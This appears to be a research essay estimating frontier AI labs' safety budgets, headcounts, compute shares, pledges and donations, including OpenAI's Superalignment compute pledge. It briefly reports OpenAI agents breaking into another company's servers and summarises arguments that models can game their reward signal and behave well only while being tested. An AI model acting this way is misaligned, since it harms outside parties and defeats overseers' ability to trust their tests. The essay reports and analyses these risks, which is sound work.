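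The filing gives less detail about what the compute was for. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans spending "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it probably doesn't have a separate line for safety in its accounts. Gan drew on the filing in detail but had to take the safety share from the September estimate.

Gan infers from the filing that compute for paying customers made up at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Everything else therefore accounted for at least 62% in 2025 and at least 73% in the first half of 2026.

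The 73% of Anthropic's compute that goes to "everything else" includes free use of Claude and employees' ordinary office work as well as research. If free users take up a lot of chips, the research share could be well below 73%, as Gan acknowledges. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 put R&D at 60% of compute spending, slightly below Gan's minimum of 62% for everything except paying customers. The two sources are consistent if free users and office work took at least a couple of per cent.

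A reasonable range for the R&D share in mid-2026 is 60 to 73%. The share would be 60% if nothing had changed since 2025, and 73% if free users and office work cost nothing and paying customers took the full 27%. Out of $40 billion a year, that is $24 billion to $29 billion for R&D compute. Six per cent of that is about $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year, or $28 million to $34 million for the week Anthropic measured.

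These figures are based on the assumption that an hour of safety compute costs the same as any other hour of compute. If Anthropic uses its newest chips for large training runs and its older ones for safety experiments, safety compute costs less than these figures. The yearly figure is also extrapolated from one week in July, which may not have been typical.

Spending on safety compute can grow quickly even if its share of total compute spending doesn't. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, so a constant 6% share for safety would also have quadrupled in dollars, without anyone deciding to make safety a higher priority. Six per cent of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025 would have been about $250 million. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share was 6% then, so we can't tell whether it has since risen or fallen.

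### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparable share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. Gan cites an estimate that R&D took about three-quarters of compute in 2024. If the even split continued, OpenAI would spend about $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026, and each percentage point of that spent on safety would be about $250 million.

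OpenAI probably has 60 to 120 technical safety researchers. At $1 million each, they would cost $60 million to $120 million a year, less than 0.5% of its spending on R&D compute. Even an exact headcount would therefore be little help in estimating OpenAI's safety budget without knowing the share of compute that goes to safety. The company's 20% compute pledge to its Superalignment team doesn't show how much it actually spent.

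For Google DeepMind, even the total is uncertain, because the lab uses Google's chips, and Google also rents chips to cloud customers and runs many other AI products. Epoch AI therefore estimates the lab's computing capacity, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, instead of its spending. The table gives its estimates for December 2025.

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
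| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

These numbers cover research, training and serving customers together, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate what share any lab uses for safety. For DeepMind, 1% of the central estimate would be about 16,000 chips. Its main safety team probably had 43 to 72 members in July 2026, so each 1% of the lab's chips would come to about 220 to 370 per member.

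### What does a safety researcher cost?

The average cost of a safety researcher isn't public for any frontier lab, but there are a few ways to estimate it. One starting point is the salary of about $550,000 that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. That was a senior job, so the average salary is probably lower, but stock, bonuses and taxes add to the cost of employing anyone.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on staff and other costs besides compute. If its headcount grew steadily, it had about 1,600 employees on average that year, so this spending came to about $1.8 million per employee. The average employee must have cost less than that, because the total includes non-staff costs.

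At two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, staff made up 36% and 60% of non-compute costs, respectively. The same shares at Anthropic would mean an average of $650,000 to $1.1 million per employee, including stock, though American and Chinese companies may divide their costs quite differently. Researchers probably cost more than the average employee, so $1 million is plausible for a safety researcher. The most sought-after people could cost twice that.

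### The budget formula

A lab's safety budget has two parts:

B = N·c + s·K

N is the number of full-time-equivalent safety researchers, c is the yearly cost of each one, s is the safety compute share, and K is the yearly cost of the lab's R&D compute. N × c is the spending on pay, and s × K is the spending on compute.

A hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on R&D compute, uses 6% of it for safety, and pays each researcher $1 million a year. Its safety compute costs $600 million however many people it employs. Its safety payroll ranges from $40 million to $300 million, because a narrow definition of "safety researcher" covers 40 of its staff and a wide one covers 300.

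| Researchers counted | Pay | Safety compute | Budget | Budget per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million | $3 million |
| 40 | $40 million | $600 million | $640 million | $16 million |

Switching from the wide definition to the narrow one cuts the budget by 29%, but it makes the budget per researcher more than five times as large. Dividing the formula by N shows why:

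B/N = c + s·K/N

A lab with fewer researchers still spends $1 million on pay for each one, but it spends more on compute per researcher because its total compute spending is fixed at $600 million. Compute is the larger part of the budget until the lab has 600 researchers, when pay and compute are equal.

A lab that wants to look careful therefore has reason to use a wide definition of "safety researcher" when it reports its headcount and a narrow one when it reports spending per researcher. It can't honestly do both, because 300 researchers with $16 million each would need $4.8 billion, more than five times what this lab spends.

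The compute figure and the headcount also have to cover the same people. If all 300 people share the $600 million of compute, dividing the total by 40 gives a meaningless number. Calculating compute per person for those 40 requires knowing how much they use themselves. In a real lab, they could use most of the compute if they train models and the others mainly write tests, or very little if they are theorists.

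### Anthropic's safety budget

The formula gives a rough budget for Anthropic at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. R&D compute is $24 billion to $29 billion a year, the safety share is 6%, and each researcher is assumed to cost $1 million. The table uses three headcounts: McAleese's 2025 figure of 40, the more likely figure of about 100 for September 2026, and the highest estimate of 212.

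| Researchers counted | Pay | Safety compute | Budget | Budget per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $40 million | $1.4 to 1.8 billion | $1.5 to 1.8 billion | $37 to 45 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $1.4 to 1.8 billion | $1.5 to 1.9 billion | $15 to 19 million |
| 212 | $212 million | $1.4 to 1.8 billion | $1.7 to 2.0 billion | $8 to 9 million |

The total hardly depends on the headcount. With 100 researchers, pay is only about 6% of the budget, so even if they cost $2 million each, the total would rise by $100 million. Raising the safety share by one percentage point would add $240 million to $290 million. Work to improve this estimate should therefore start with the safety share, since its 6% figure comes from one week of rough labels, and leave salaries until last.

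The budget per researcher is much less certain. It's probably too high in the first row because Anthropic measured all the compute used for safety work, regardless of who did it. That presumably includes compute used by evaluators, safeguards researchers and perhaps capability researchers who were helping, many of whom McAleese didn't count.

The $15 million to $19 million per safety researcher is better compared with spending per capability researcher at the same lab than with a university laboratory's budget, next to which it seems lavish. Anthropic put 94% of its R&D compute into work it didn't count as safety, nearly 16 times as much as it put into safety. Its safety researchers therefore have more compute each than its other researchers only if the others outnumber them by more than about 16 to 1. With 100 safety researchers, the break-even point is about 1,570 other researchers.

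Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, including its sales, legal and policy staff, and it's unclear how many of them used R&D compute. If 1,000 did, each non-safety researcher had $23 million to $27 million of compute, compared with $14 million to $18 million for each safety researcher. If 2,000 did, each non-safety researcher had $11 million to $14 million, less than each safety researcher. Some of the 94% also went to mixed work by alignment researchers, so the safety team had more compute than these figures show.

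Comparing labs by spending per researcher can be misleading. If xAI had given the two or three people on its 2025 safety team 1% of the computing capacity it had at the end of that year, each would have had 2,000 to 3,000 chips. Dividing 1% of Anthropic's capacity among 100 people gives about 120 chips each. xAI would have looked roughly 20 times as generous because its safety team was so small.

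### Could Anthropic afford to spend more?

Anthropic could afford to double its safety budget. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in adjusted profit. Assuming 100 researchers, the safety budget is roughly $390 million to $460 million per quarter, so doubling it would have used a fifth to a quarter of that profit. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand.

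Chips are harder to find than money. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. Until more chips arrive, any extra ones for safety research therefore have to be taken from customers or capability research. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, or 20 years' worth at the third-quarter rate, which means many more chips are on the way.

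The shortage also means that safety compute costs Anthropic more than the company pays for it. At the 2025 gross margin of 40%, each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in about $1.67 of revenue. If Anthropic could have sold all its safety compute at that rate, it gave up $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion of sales a year. Gan argues that the company probably values research compute even more than the revenue it would bring in, since it seems to hold back compute that customers would buy. Delaying a model for safety reasons can also cost money, which the formula doesn't include.

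### When compute does the research

The formula treats people and compute as separate, but AI agents are starting to make that distinction less clear. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. When an agent designs and runs a safety experiment, its labour appears in the budget as compute, so a lab could double the amount of safety research it does this way without increasing its headcount.

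*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that compute is wasted without ideas worth testing. It uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling compute alone raises progress by 37%, and doubling labour alone raises it by 46%.

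The model describes progress in making AI more capable, and nobody has shown that the same exponents apply to safety research. If they did, doubling a team of 100 would cost Anthropic about $100 million a year, whereas doubling its safety compute would cost at least 14 times as much and achieve slightly less. The model also counts AI agents as labour. If agents already do a large part of Anthropic's safety research, hiring 100 more people would fall far short of doubling total labour, and some compute spending is really spending on labour.

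## How does staffing compare with what labs have promised and donated?

The best-known promise of resources for AI safety is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to put 20% of its computing power into aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. OpenAI made the pledge when it launched its Superalignment team, which it closed ten months later. The company has described the pledge in more than one way, so whether it has kept it depends on which description is used.

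### What did OpenAI promise?

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the pledge, adding that it would dedicate the compute "over the next four years" to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

The first version reads like a promise to the team, while the second is a promise to work on a problem. OpenAI went on to call the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

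It's also unclear whether "secured to date" covers only the chips OpenAI was running in July 2023 or also chips it had contracted for but not yet received. Some readers at the time thought it meant nearly all the compute OpenAI expected to have through 2027.

The timing is even less clear. A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that nobody ever explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The first schedule would provide four times as much compute as the second.

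Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, seemed pleased, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

### Did the team get the compute?

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. The team's share of OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets was far smaller, and OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets.

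Most of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. The team would have depended less on him if OpenAI had agreed on a way to calculate the 20%.

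All these sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But when Leike resigned, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. The team did do some research, including experiments published in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

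In July 2024, five US senators asked in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) whether the company planned to honour the commitment and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the commitment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). By answering yes, it avoided having to give the percentage.

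NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* quotes Altman as writing the next day that the 20% of compute was for "safety efforts across the entire company". He was disputing who was supposed to get the compute, not how much the Superalignment team received.

Altman has a point about the other teams, because OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected many of them to contribute. But he also replaced "superintelligence alignment" with safety in general, which the original announcement supports much less. OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, so it's hard to believe that the 20% was meant for testing ChatGPT.

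The change of wording makes the promise much easier to keep, because Altman's version counts all testing of models under development. Kahn reports that in May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasize such testing more than theoretical ways of making future models safe.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the share of compute it has delivered, and the four years don't end until July 2027. Its plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute". That could be a reason to leave most of the compute until late, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI kept refusing chips to the people trying to build the system.

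### Why 20% of 2023 compute is about 1% today

In 2023 OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had then, and it has far more now. Its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts those figures into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Computing power grew faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt.

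If OpenAI had "secured" about 100,000 of these chips when it made the pledge, 20% would be 20,000 chips. The table shows what share of OpenAI's compute those 20,000 chips would make up later.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100 equivalents | 20,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2% |
| 2026, if it quadruples again | 6.8 million | 0.3% |

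The starting figure is rough. OpenAI was running fewer chips in July 2023 than in December, but it may have had more under contract.

On the most generous reading of the timing, OpenAI's promise to safety research amounted to 20,000 chips for four years, or 80,000 chip-years. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done that much work in 17 days. On the 5%-a-year reading, they could have done the promised work in just over four days.

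The pledge also looks modest in dollars. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had an average of about a million of these chips, so a chip-year cost roughly $15,000. At that price, the whole four-year pledge was worth between $300 million and $1.2 billion. By mid-2026, Anthropic's 6% for safety was probably worth more each year than OpenAI's entire 20% pledge.

OpenAI may well keep its promise as Altman describes it. If OpenAI devoted 6% of its 2026 R&D compute to safety, as Anthropic did in the one week it measured, it would spend about $1.5 billion in one year, more than the entire pledge. But the Superalignment team needed the chips in 2023 and 2024, when 20,000 chips were a large part of OpenAI's total.

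In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the monitored work costs $100, the monitoring costs another $20, or a sixth of the total. The 20% applies only to monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's compute. Running a monitor is mostly not research, but it would probably count as one of Altman's "safety efforts". If so, monitoring $6 billion worth of work would cost about $1.2 billion, which would use up the whole pledge even on the most generous reading.

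### Which other commitments can outsiders check?

On 21 July 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI's pledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models before release and to prioritise research on the risks of AI. OpenAI's pledge had included a number, but these commitments didn't specify any number of researchers or amount of money, so a company with one safety researcher could claim to be prioritising the research. The senators also asked OpenAI for documents showing how it planned to meet these commitments.

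The labs' own safety frameworks are more specific, but mostly about tests and safeguards. A lab that promises to test every new model for dangerous skills can keep that promise with five evaluators or fifty, and the published result might look the same.

Labs sometimes lose a good deal of research time by following their safety frameworks. In August 2026, after strong results in internal tests, OpenAI couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its framework. Partly because of this and partly because of July's break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, Constantin reports. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. These pauses were a real commitment of resources, but they wouldn't appear in a headcount or, for the most part, in a safety budget.

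| Commitment | What the lab promised | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge, July 2023 | 20% of the compute it had secured | Not without records of chip use and an agreed definition |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Priority for research on AI risks | No, because there is no number |
| Anthropic's goal of breaking its own filters, February 2026 | A result at least as good as its bug bounty | Partly; Anthropic judged the result itself |
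| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% extra compute on the riskiest work | Only with access to the company's systems |
| OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026 | On-site access for four organisations | Yes, because the four can say whether they got it |

The last of these is the easiest to check because its recipients don't work for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The Superalignment team was in a much weaker position to complain. Kahn reports that departing employees had to agree in writing not to criticise the company or risk losing their equity, though OpenAI later dropped that policy.

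### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. This is the largest charitable commitment from any lab. The foundation didn't say how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

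The best available payment figures come from a weak source, *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), a Sina Finance article labeled as AI-written from public information. It gives the OpenAI Foundation's grants as about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, the Foundation approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to give away the full $25 billion.

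At most about $500,000 of the 2025 money could have gone to technical safety, because the Foundation gave the other $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States. $500,000 would employ two outside researchers for a year at $250,000 each. Some of it may have gone to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does safety research. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page from a database of grant-makers, lists the Center as a recipient in both 2024 and 2025.

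The OpenAI Foundation has continued its community grants. It announced another $9.5 million in *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and in October 2026 it awarded $50 million to 163 non-profits that provide local services, arts and journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). These grants now total $100 million and may do a lot of good, but they don't pay for technical safety research.

The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 funding is more promising for safety researchers. The Foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and programmes it hasn't announced yet. OpenAI says the resilience programme, run by co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, will pay for independent testing, better industry standards and basic research on preventing and detecting safety problems.

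But that covers only one part of the programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the Foundation lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle", whereas it says the early OpenAI team thought success depended primarily on solving alignment.

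If the Foundation divided the $1 billion equally among the three programmes it has named, and the resilience money equally among the four areas, AI model safety would get about $83 million. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, since nothing suggests that the Foundation divides its money equally.

It's also debatable how far this counts as outside money. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Most of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, worth perhaps $167 billion at the end of 2025, so its grants to safety researchers depend on the commercial success of the company whose models those researchers may criticise.

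### Grants and fellowships from the labs

Direct gifts from the labs for technical safety are much smaller and easier to classify. In February 2026 OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026). All of it is for alignment research. OpenAI was on course to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, which is about $7.5 million every 80 minutes.

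Two earlier funds were similar in size. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up that summer, announced a safety fund of more than $10 million, partly from philanthropists. That December OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research, with help from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The grants included one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

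Anthropic has a fellows programme in which its researchers supervise outsiders for several months. Such a fellowship is partly a donation and partly a long job interview. While it lasts, the lab pays for the fellow's safety research but doesn't include the fellow in its staff numbers. If the lab then hires the fellow, its headcount goes up by one even though the same person is doing the same work.

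A gift with "safety" in its title may not fund technical safety research. In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million for research on AI and children, to help develop ways of measuring the risks and opportunities (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). Most of the money will presumably fund research on children rather than on how models behave.

Political donations don't belong in any of these totals. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That is twice the size of OpenAI's alignment grants and may lead to laws that make AI safer, but it doesn't fund safety researchers.

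### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges cover the founders' own wealth, so they don't affect Anthropic's safety budget. The founders also haven't promised the money to technical safety, and could give it all to global health.

The sums could still be very large. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026 and had fallen towards $1 trillion nine days later. At $1 trillion, every 1% of the company that the founders own is worth $10 billion, and 80% of that is $8 billion. If they gave 1% of the $8 billion to technical safety research, it would receive $80 million, more than ten times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

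The fall in the share price also shows why it's risky to count pledged shares as cash. A charity that had based its plans on the first day's price would have had to cut them by about two-fifths before the end of the month.

| Donor | Amount and date | Paid so far | For technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, October 2025 | Several hundred million dollars by August 2026 | Part of one programme; share unknown |
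| OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million, February 2026 | Unknown | All |
| Frontier Model Forum and partners | Over $10 million, October 2023 | Unknown | Probably most |
| OpenAI and Schmidt, alignment grants | $10 million, December 2023 | Unknown | All |
| OpenAI, research on children | $2 million, November 2026 | Unknown | Little or none |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their equity, reported October 2026 | Unknown | Not specified |

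### How many researchers would the money pay for?

A researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year. A researcher at a university or non-profit might cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, while a safety researcher at a frontier lab probably costs about $1 million. At those rates, $10 million would pay for about 40 researcher-years outside the labs or 10 inside them.

| Money | Amount | Researcher-years at $250,000 | Researcher-years at $1 million |
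|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 30 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI and Schmidt's alignment grants | $10 million | 40 | 10 |
| 1% of $8 billion from Anthropic's founders | $80 million | 320 | 80 |
| OpenAI Foundation, if it divided its money equally | $83 million | 332 | 83 |

The first two rows are real commitments and the last two are only illustrations.

OpenAI probably has 60 to 120 technical safety researchers of its own. Its $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project buys about as much research time as they put in over three to six months. At lab salaries, the same money would pay those researchers for only three to six weeks, so the gift buys about four times as much research time, counting salaries alone.

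A gift is also usually spread over several years. One that funds thirty researcher-years could support ten people for three years, after which they would need another grant. OpenAI's 60 to 120 people stay on staff for as long as the company chooses to keep them.

Anthropic's safety budget comes to about $15 million to $19 million per researcher, nearly all of it for compute. If grant-holders had the same resources, including compute, $7.5 million would support at most half a researcher for a year. Some research needs far less, but an outside researcher with $250,000 can't repeat an experiment that cost a lab millions of dollars.

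A shortage of researchers would limit what larger gifts could achieve. McAleese counted 604 technical safety researchers in the whole field in 2025, so adding 332 would expand the field by over half. Nobody could find and train that many good researchers in a year, and a funder in a hurry would probably pay people who already work on safety to change employers.

### Why labs may find it easier to give than to hire

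A donation doesn't use any of the lab's chips. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that OpenAI was less willing to part with chips than with anything else. OpenAI's leaders were turning down the team's requests for compute around the time the company announced $10 million in outside grants. The company could raise more money from investors, but chips were scarce.

Donations are also easier to stop than salaries, since a one-off grant ends on a known date and an employee expects to be paid every year. New employees need managers and interesting work too. Shah's warning about expanding a team by more than about 25% in a short time applies even to rich labs, so a lab with plenty of cash may be unable to hire as fast as it can donate.

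Labs may also have a less flattering reason to prefer grants to hiring, which is that they want credit for supporting safety research without much interference. An employee can object to a launch in a meeting, and an influential one may manage to delay it, while a university researcher with a grant usually learns about the model when the public does. The labs' motives are hard to know from outside, and the other explanations are consistent with the same behaviour.

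Labs also have good reasons to pay outsiders. Some researchers won't work for a frontier lab, and outsiders can pursue ideas that no lab's managers would choose. When OpenAI announced its gift to the Alignment Project, it said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe and beneficial, which is surely right.

### What outside researchers lack

Besides lacking compute, outsiders usually can't access the most capable models before release. They can do a lot of interpretability research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. But the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they may not show problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

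Outsiders also can't see how a lab trained its model or read its internal records of what went wrong. Someone investigating why a model broke into another company's servers would want the training data, earlier versions of the model and the full logs of what it did. A lab's own safety researchers can ask a colleague for these, but an outsider has to negotiate with the lab, which can refuse.

The embedded assessments that OpenAI began in November 2026 should fill some of these gaps. The assessors work in a secure environment at the company and can talk to employees. The assessments have procedures for resolving disputes and rules about conflicts of interest and when the assessors can publish. Only four organisations will have this access at first, so it doesn't help a university group with an Alignment Project grant.

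Outside researchers can't change a lab's models, even with ample funding and full access. If a grant-holder finds a better way to train models to be honest, someone at the lab has to read the paper, test the method on the lab's own models and persuade the people in charge of the next training run to use it. The lab's own safety researchers are the most likely to do that, so a lab with very few of them will get less out of the outside research it funds.

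## Are safety teams too small, and is headcount the right measure?

The usual argument that frontier labs employ too few safety researchers has four premises, each with serious critics: AI could do enormous harm, nobody yet knows how to prevent it, more researchers would help, and the labs can afford to hire them.

### How large is the risk?

Some of the starkest warnings come from the labs' own staff. On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researchers warned of a double-digit percentage chance that rogue superintelligent AI would destroy humanity (Axios, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

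These odds are personal judgements, and people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The warnings also don't directly support hiring more safety researchers, because the executives and researchers in Axios' report were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Slowing down would help the labs' existing safety researchers, since a team of 100 can do twice as much work without hiring anyone if it has two years instead of one to prepare for a new model.

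Other researchers think the danger is overstated. In 2024 Goldman listed three prominent ones: Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist. They argued that AGI was decades away, that AI could help with climate change and pandemics, and that a fixation on extinction would lead to laws that stifle innovation.

Their view of the timing looks less plausible now. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. But neither fact shows that AI could wipe out humanity, so a sceptic can accept both and still think the risk of extinction is small.

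Counting only shareholders' money, another 100 safety researchers at Anthropic would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of a disaster that destroyed the company by 0.17 percentage points. Anthropic spends roughly $15 million to $19 million a year per safety researcher, nearly all of it on compute, so 100 more with the same resources would cost about $1.7 billion a year. The calculation cautiously assumes that the company is worth $1 trillion, which is less than its valuation when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

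If that chance is 10% a year, the new researchers would have to remove about a sixtieth of it to pay for themselves. At 1%, they would have to remove a sixth. At 0.1%, they wouldn't pay for themselves even if they removed all of it. Counting the harm to everyone else greatly reduces the share they would have to remove, so you could reject the hires on grounds of cost only if you were very confident that the risk is tiny or that the researchers would achieve nothing.

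### Would more people help?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explain why the technical problems are hard. The reward signal that trains a model usually captures only part of what its developers want, so the model can learn to earn reward without doing what they intended. Training data also never covers every situation, and a model may pursue the wrong goal in a new one. Tests may not reveal this, because a capable model could behave well only during them.

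They argue that bigger models won't solve these problems by themselves. Some kinds of robustness improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. They also estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. That estimate is several years old and covers all of AI, but it supports hiring more safety researchers, because a neglected problem is more likely to have easy results left to find.

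Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the safety problems in time, and that some may need "leaps of progress". If a problem needs one deep idea, fifty more people running experiments may not find it. Hiring is more likely to help with work that divides easily, such as testing more models in more situations.

Safety specialists often invent the methods that everyone else uses. Goldman reports that some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons came from people who were studying how to control future AGI. Product engineers can apply such methods, but they are unlikely to spend a year developing one when they have a launch date to meet. So the number of specialists matters even if, as critics commonly object, safety is part of everyone's job and a count of specialists misses most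 of the work.

Skilled people are also scarce, and the experienced ones have to train the rest. If a lab can expand its safety team by 25% a year, in line with Shah's warning about fast expansion, a team of 100 takes just over three years to double.

This is a good reason not to triple a team by next summer, but it doesn't justify keeping the team at its present size. OpenAI planned to expand its whole workforce by 78% in nine months, so it evidently thought it could find and train people for other jobs. The labs also employ many capability researchers who already have most of the skills. They would need time to learn the subject, and some wouldn't want to switch, but the main drawback of moving 50 of them would be slower capability research. To that extent, the shortage of safety researchers reflects the labs' priorities.

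### Can the labs afford it?

Money is not the obstacle for the richest labs. *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The money raised would pay for the extra 100 researchers and their compute for nearly 50 years.

Competition is a stronger objection. Chips that a lab gives to safety research can't help it keep up with its rivals, and a lab that falls behind may lose the customers who fund the rest of its work. Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic that the company and OpenAI were focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). A lab in that position could pay for more safety research but might be unwilling to fall behind to do it. A common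 rule would remove much of this objection, at least among the labs it covered.

The labs' defenders can also point out that hiring salespeople lowers the safety share even while the safety team grows. But the team may still be growing too slowly, because the amount of safety work depends on how many models and agents a lab builds and how capable they are. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. A safety team that doubled over the same period would have ended it with half as many people per dollar of compute.

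### The one-third proposal

The best-known target for safety spending comes from Bengio and colleagues, who call on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on the problems they list and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They describe this as comparable to what the companies spend on capabilities.

The target sets a share of budget rather than headcount, and it covers work beyond technical safety research in the strict sense, including reducing bias, representing the values of different populations, and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. A lab could meet it with a few hundred researchers, or with a hundred who had a large number of chips.

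The one-third figure is a judgement about what the stakes justify, and the same reasons could support a quarter or a half. But the labs are so far below it that the exact fraction hardly matters yet. The estimated 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic uses for safety would have to rise more than fivefold to reach one-third. If the mixed work and misuse filters left out of that estimate took another 6%, the total would still have to rise almost threefold.

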